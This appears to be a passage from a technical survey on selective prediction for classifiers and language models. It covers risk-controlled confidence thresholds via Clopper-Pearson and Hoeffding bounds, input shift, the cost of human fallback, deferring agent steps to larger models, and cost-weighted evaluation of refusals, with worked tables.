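Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a method for setting that margin. The user supplies a trained model, a confidence score, $m$ labelled calibration cases, a target error rate $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the score, but a poor score lowers the retention.

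The margin comes from an upper bound on the true error rate. If a threshold retains $n$ cases and $k$ of them are wrong, the bound is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta'$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. At any error rate above the bound, that probability is less than $\delta'$. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. If 100 retained cases contain no errors and $\delta'$ is 0.05, the bound is 3%, so this result isn't enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1%.

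The search for a threshold then goes as follows:

1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence.
2. Try the threshold that retains about half of them, and compute the bound.
3. If the bound is below $r^*$, try retaining more. If not, try retaining fewer.
4. Halve the remaining range each time, for $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ checks in all.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by chance. The method therefore sets $\delta'$ to $\delta$ divided by the number of checks, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$.

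Take 1,000 calibration answers, a target of 10% and a $\delta$ of 0.05. There are ten checks, each with a $\delta'$ of 0.005, and the first four might be:

| Answers retained | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 6.8% | retain more |
| 750 | 90 | 12.0% | 15.4% | retain fewer |
| 625 | 41 | 6.6% | 9.5% | retain more |
| 687 | 60 | 8.7% | 11.9% | retain fewer |

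The other six checks narrow down the threshold between 625 and 687 answers. Reading the target straight off the curve would have retained at least 687, so the guarantee costs some retention. (As printed, the algorithm returns the last threshold it checked, even if that one failed. It is safer to keep the last one that passed.)

The guarantee is that, with probability of at least 95% over the choice of calibration data, the true error rate among accepted answers is below the bound. It holds only if the calibration cases and future inputs are drawn independently from the same source. The true error rate is a long-run average, so smaller batches can exceed it. If it is exactly 10%, 42% of batches of 100 accepted answers will contain more than 10 errors. The rate for a particular language or topic can also be far higher than the average.

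Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers with a $\delta$ of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, they report a guaranteed error rate of 1% with 78% of the images retained, and the error rate on separate test images was 0.92%. The method is sound, but their published bounds are tighter than their own equation allows. In this case, 31 of the 3,911 retained calibration images were misclassified, for which the equation gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the 0.99% in their table.

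The equation also works only for right/wrong labels. For quality graded on a scale of 0 to 100, Hoeffding's inequality can replace it, though the bound is looser. With 625 retained translations and a $\delta'$ of 0.005, the margin is 6.5 points.

### Molecules and generated answers

*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to identifying molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. The model ranks up to 256 candidate molecules for each spectrum. The paper uses half of its 17,556 test spectra to set the threshold and the other half to check it. When a prediction counted as an error only if the right molecule was missing from the top 20, the method retained up to 87% of the spectra at a target error rate of 50%. That target was lenient, since the error rate without any rejection was about 52%. When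 the top candidate had to be right, which it was for only 13% of the spectra, the method could retain just a small subset.

The error rate on the second half stayed below the target at every setting tested. However, the bound assumes independent spectra, and these came from only 2,998 molecules, so they are not independent.

For generated answers, *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) combines the same bound with semantic entropy. It starts at a strict threshold and loosens it step by step until the bound first exceeds the target. It can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes the check, which has a probability of at most $\delta$, so it doesn't need to divide $\delta$ among the checks. Taken literally, the paper's formula requires every stricter threshold to pass too, which is impossible because the strictest ones retain too few answers. With a 10% target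 and a $\delta$ of 0.05, any threshold that retains fewer than 29 answers fails even if all of them are right, so in practice the search has to start with a few dozen answers retained.

On TriviaQA, the average error rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed below the target for all five language models. An answer counted as correct if a neural network scored its similarity to the reference answer above 0.7. The guarantee therefore applies only to the rate of answers that fail this test, and the rate of false answers could be higher.

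Lin and Dong's comparison on CoQA shows how much retention the safer thresholds cost at the 15% target:

| How the threshold was set | Retained, Llama | Divisions above target, Llama | Retained, Qwen | Divisions above target, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight off the calibration data | 55.8% | 67% | 61.4% | 61% |
| Lin and Dong's own rule | 42.6% | 14% | 49.8% | 11% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 35.4% | 3% | 42.7% | 2% |
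| Hoeffding bound | 30.1% | 1% | 36.4% | 0% |

The Clopper–Pearson bound gives a threshold that rarely fails, but it lowers retention by about 20 points. Lin and Dong's own rule is a compromise that guarantees control only as the calibration set grows without limit. The printed formula for their rule would also reject everything, so they must have run a modified version. At a target of 5%, their rule found no usable threshold in 16% of the divisions. No thresholding method can help if even the model's most confident answers contain too many errors.

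Another way to avoid dividing $\delta$ is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled data and check it once on a second set. For the 687 answers in the example, a single check would lower the bound from 11.9% to 10.7%. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses this method for answers to mathematical problems. Its guarantee covers only the complete, frozen system, so changing any part requires a new check. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses the same bound for language models that judge other models' answers and may decline to give a verdict.

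### When the inputs change

A threshold is a value on the score's numerical scale, so it can fail even when the ranking stays as good as before. Suppose uncertainty scores on the calibration data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an output with a score of $u$ is wrong with probability $u/2$. A threshold of 0.4 then retains 40% of the outputs with an error rate of 10%. The inputs might change in several ways:

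| Change in the inputs | Retained at a threshold of 0.4 | Error rate among retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% |
| All scores rise by 0.2 | 20% | 5% |
| All scores fall by half | 80% | 20% |
| Scores stay the same, errors become twice as common | 40% | 20% |

The first three rows have the same retention curve because the outputs and their order are the same. Redrawing the curve on the new inputs would not reveal that the system was now delivering only half as many outputs as the 10% target allowed, or making errors at twice the intended rate. The three commercial models that Yao and colleagues tested on voice-assistant requests had a similar problem, with one confidence threshold giving very different retentions across languages.

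Monitoring the share of accepted outputs would reveal the second and third cases without labels. In both, resetting the threshold to retain the most certain 40% of the new outputs would also bring the error rate back to 10%. The last case leaves retention unchanged, so detecting it requires labelling a sample of the new outputs.

### The cost of rejected outputs

The discard curve leaves out rejected outputs, and the replacement curve is computed as if someone corrected them perfectly and for free. Suppose the system in the 1,000-answer example keeps the 500 most certain answers and a person redoes the rest, getting 5% of them wrong. The discard curve shows an error rate of 4% and the replacement curve 2%. But the person adds 25 errors to the system's 20, so the error rate for users is 4.5%. The true rate may be higher, since the rejected questions are probably hard for people too.

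If redoing an answer costs $c$, an error costs $L$ and the person is wrong with probability $h$, it is cheaper to keep an answer when its own probability of error $p$ satisfies

$$p < h + \frac{c}{L}$$

If an error costs ten times as much as redoing an answer and $h$ is 5%, the limit is 15%. This limit applies to the next answer kept, whereas the curve shows the average error rate over all answers kept so far. In the example, the average is only 8.7% at 687 answers, but 19 of the last 62 answers (31%) are wrong. Even the 125 answers between 500 and 625 have an error rate of 17%, which is above the limit, so the threshold with the lowest cost probably keeps not many more than 500 answers.

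### Handing steps to a larger model

The fallback can also be a larger model. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one. At each step, the small model reasons and proposes an action. If the action's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. Unlike discarding a finished run, this can prevent a mistake because it happens before the agent acts.

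They computed uncertainty from the action alone, because it predicted bad steps better than the text of the reasoning did. With perplexity as the score, the PRR was 0.399 for actions and 0.193 for reasoning, with GPT-5.2 judging which steps were bad. They set the threshold by budget, choosing the value that would have called the large model five times per run in 100 runs of the small model. The results for 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game, with Qwen3-80B as the small model were:

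| Setup | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Random steps go to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Uncertain steps go to GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | about $45 |
| Random steps go to Qwen3-480B | 76.0% | $13.84 |
| Uncertain steps go to Qwen3-480B | 79.0% | $15.39 |
| Qwen3-480B alone | 79.3% | $52.44 |

Handing about 15% of the steps to a large model matched the large models' performance at roughly a third of the cost. But random handovers to GPT-5.2 achieved 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement, so most of the benefit came from using the large model at all. With standard errors of about one to three points, the advantage over random handovers is uncertain for any one pair of models, though it appeared in every combination tested.

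On MiniGrid, a set of navigation tasks, Qwen3-80B completed 95% of the tasks when it handed uncertain steps to GPT-5.2, compared with 85.5% for Qwen3-80B alone and 99% for GPT-5.2 alone. A retention curve for Qwen3-80B couldn't have predicted the remaining gap, because it shows where the small model goes wrong but not whether the large model would do better at those steps.

ReDAct also changes its own inputs. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold on runs in which the small model made every decision. Once the large model starts to intervene, the agent reaches different situations, and the later uncertainty scores shift. The number of calls to the large model then differed slightly from the budget. They suggest adjusting the threshold during a trial period in which the large model can take over decisions.

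### When some errors cost more than others

A target error rate treats all errors alike. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, prove that two systems can have the same accuracy and the same AURC but differ in usefulness because one is more confident in its costly mistakes. Suppose two systems give the same four answers, two right and two wrong. One wrong answer is a film's release date, with a cost of 1, and the other is a drug dose, with a cost of 9. The systems rank them as follows:

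| Rank | System S | System T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most certain) | right | right |
| 2 | wrong date | wrong dose |
| 3 | right | right |
| 4 | wrong dose | wrong date |

Both have errors at ranks 2 and 4, so both have an AURC of 0.33. Lei and colleagues give a right answer a value of +1, a wrong one minus its cost, and an unnecessary refusal −2 in their main setting. The total value then depends on how many answers each system gives:

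| Answers given | Total value, system S | Total value, system T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | −4 | −12 |
| 3 | −1 | −9 |
| 4 | −8 | −8 |

System S is far better at two or three answers. Lei and colleagues summarize this kind of curve with UtilityAUC, the area under it, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. A retention curve also shows the difference if it weights each error by its cost, which raises the AURC to 0.83 for S and 2.5 for T. They point out that such a curve still leaves out the value of right answers.

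With unequal costs, one threshold for all questions is no longer the best policy. If a wrong answer costs $L$ and a refusal costs $C$, the model should answer when its probability of being right is at least

$$\frac{L - C}{1 + L}$$

With a refusal cost of 2, the threshold is 70% for the drug dose and below zero for the film, so the model should always answer the question about the film. Applying the rule requires a calibrated probability and an estimate of the cost, neither of which a good ranking provides.

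UtilityBench has 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse, for example because they lack necessary information. Language models estimated how serious an error on each question would be by comparing questions in groups of four. On a sample of 1,500 questions, their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with human raters' ranking. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered fewer of the answerable questions correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol (62% vs. 75%) but had a higher UtilityAUC (0.82 vs. 0.73). It refused 92% of the questions that called for refusal, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

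That comparison provides little evidence about uncertainty scores, because the main experiment ranked responses only by whether the model answered or refused. It also favours cautious models, since refusal is the correct response to so many of the questions. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions and five models, ranking the same responses by the model's stated confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07.
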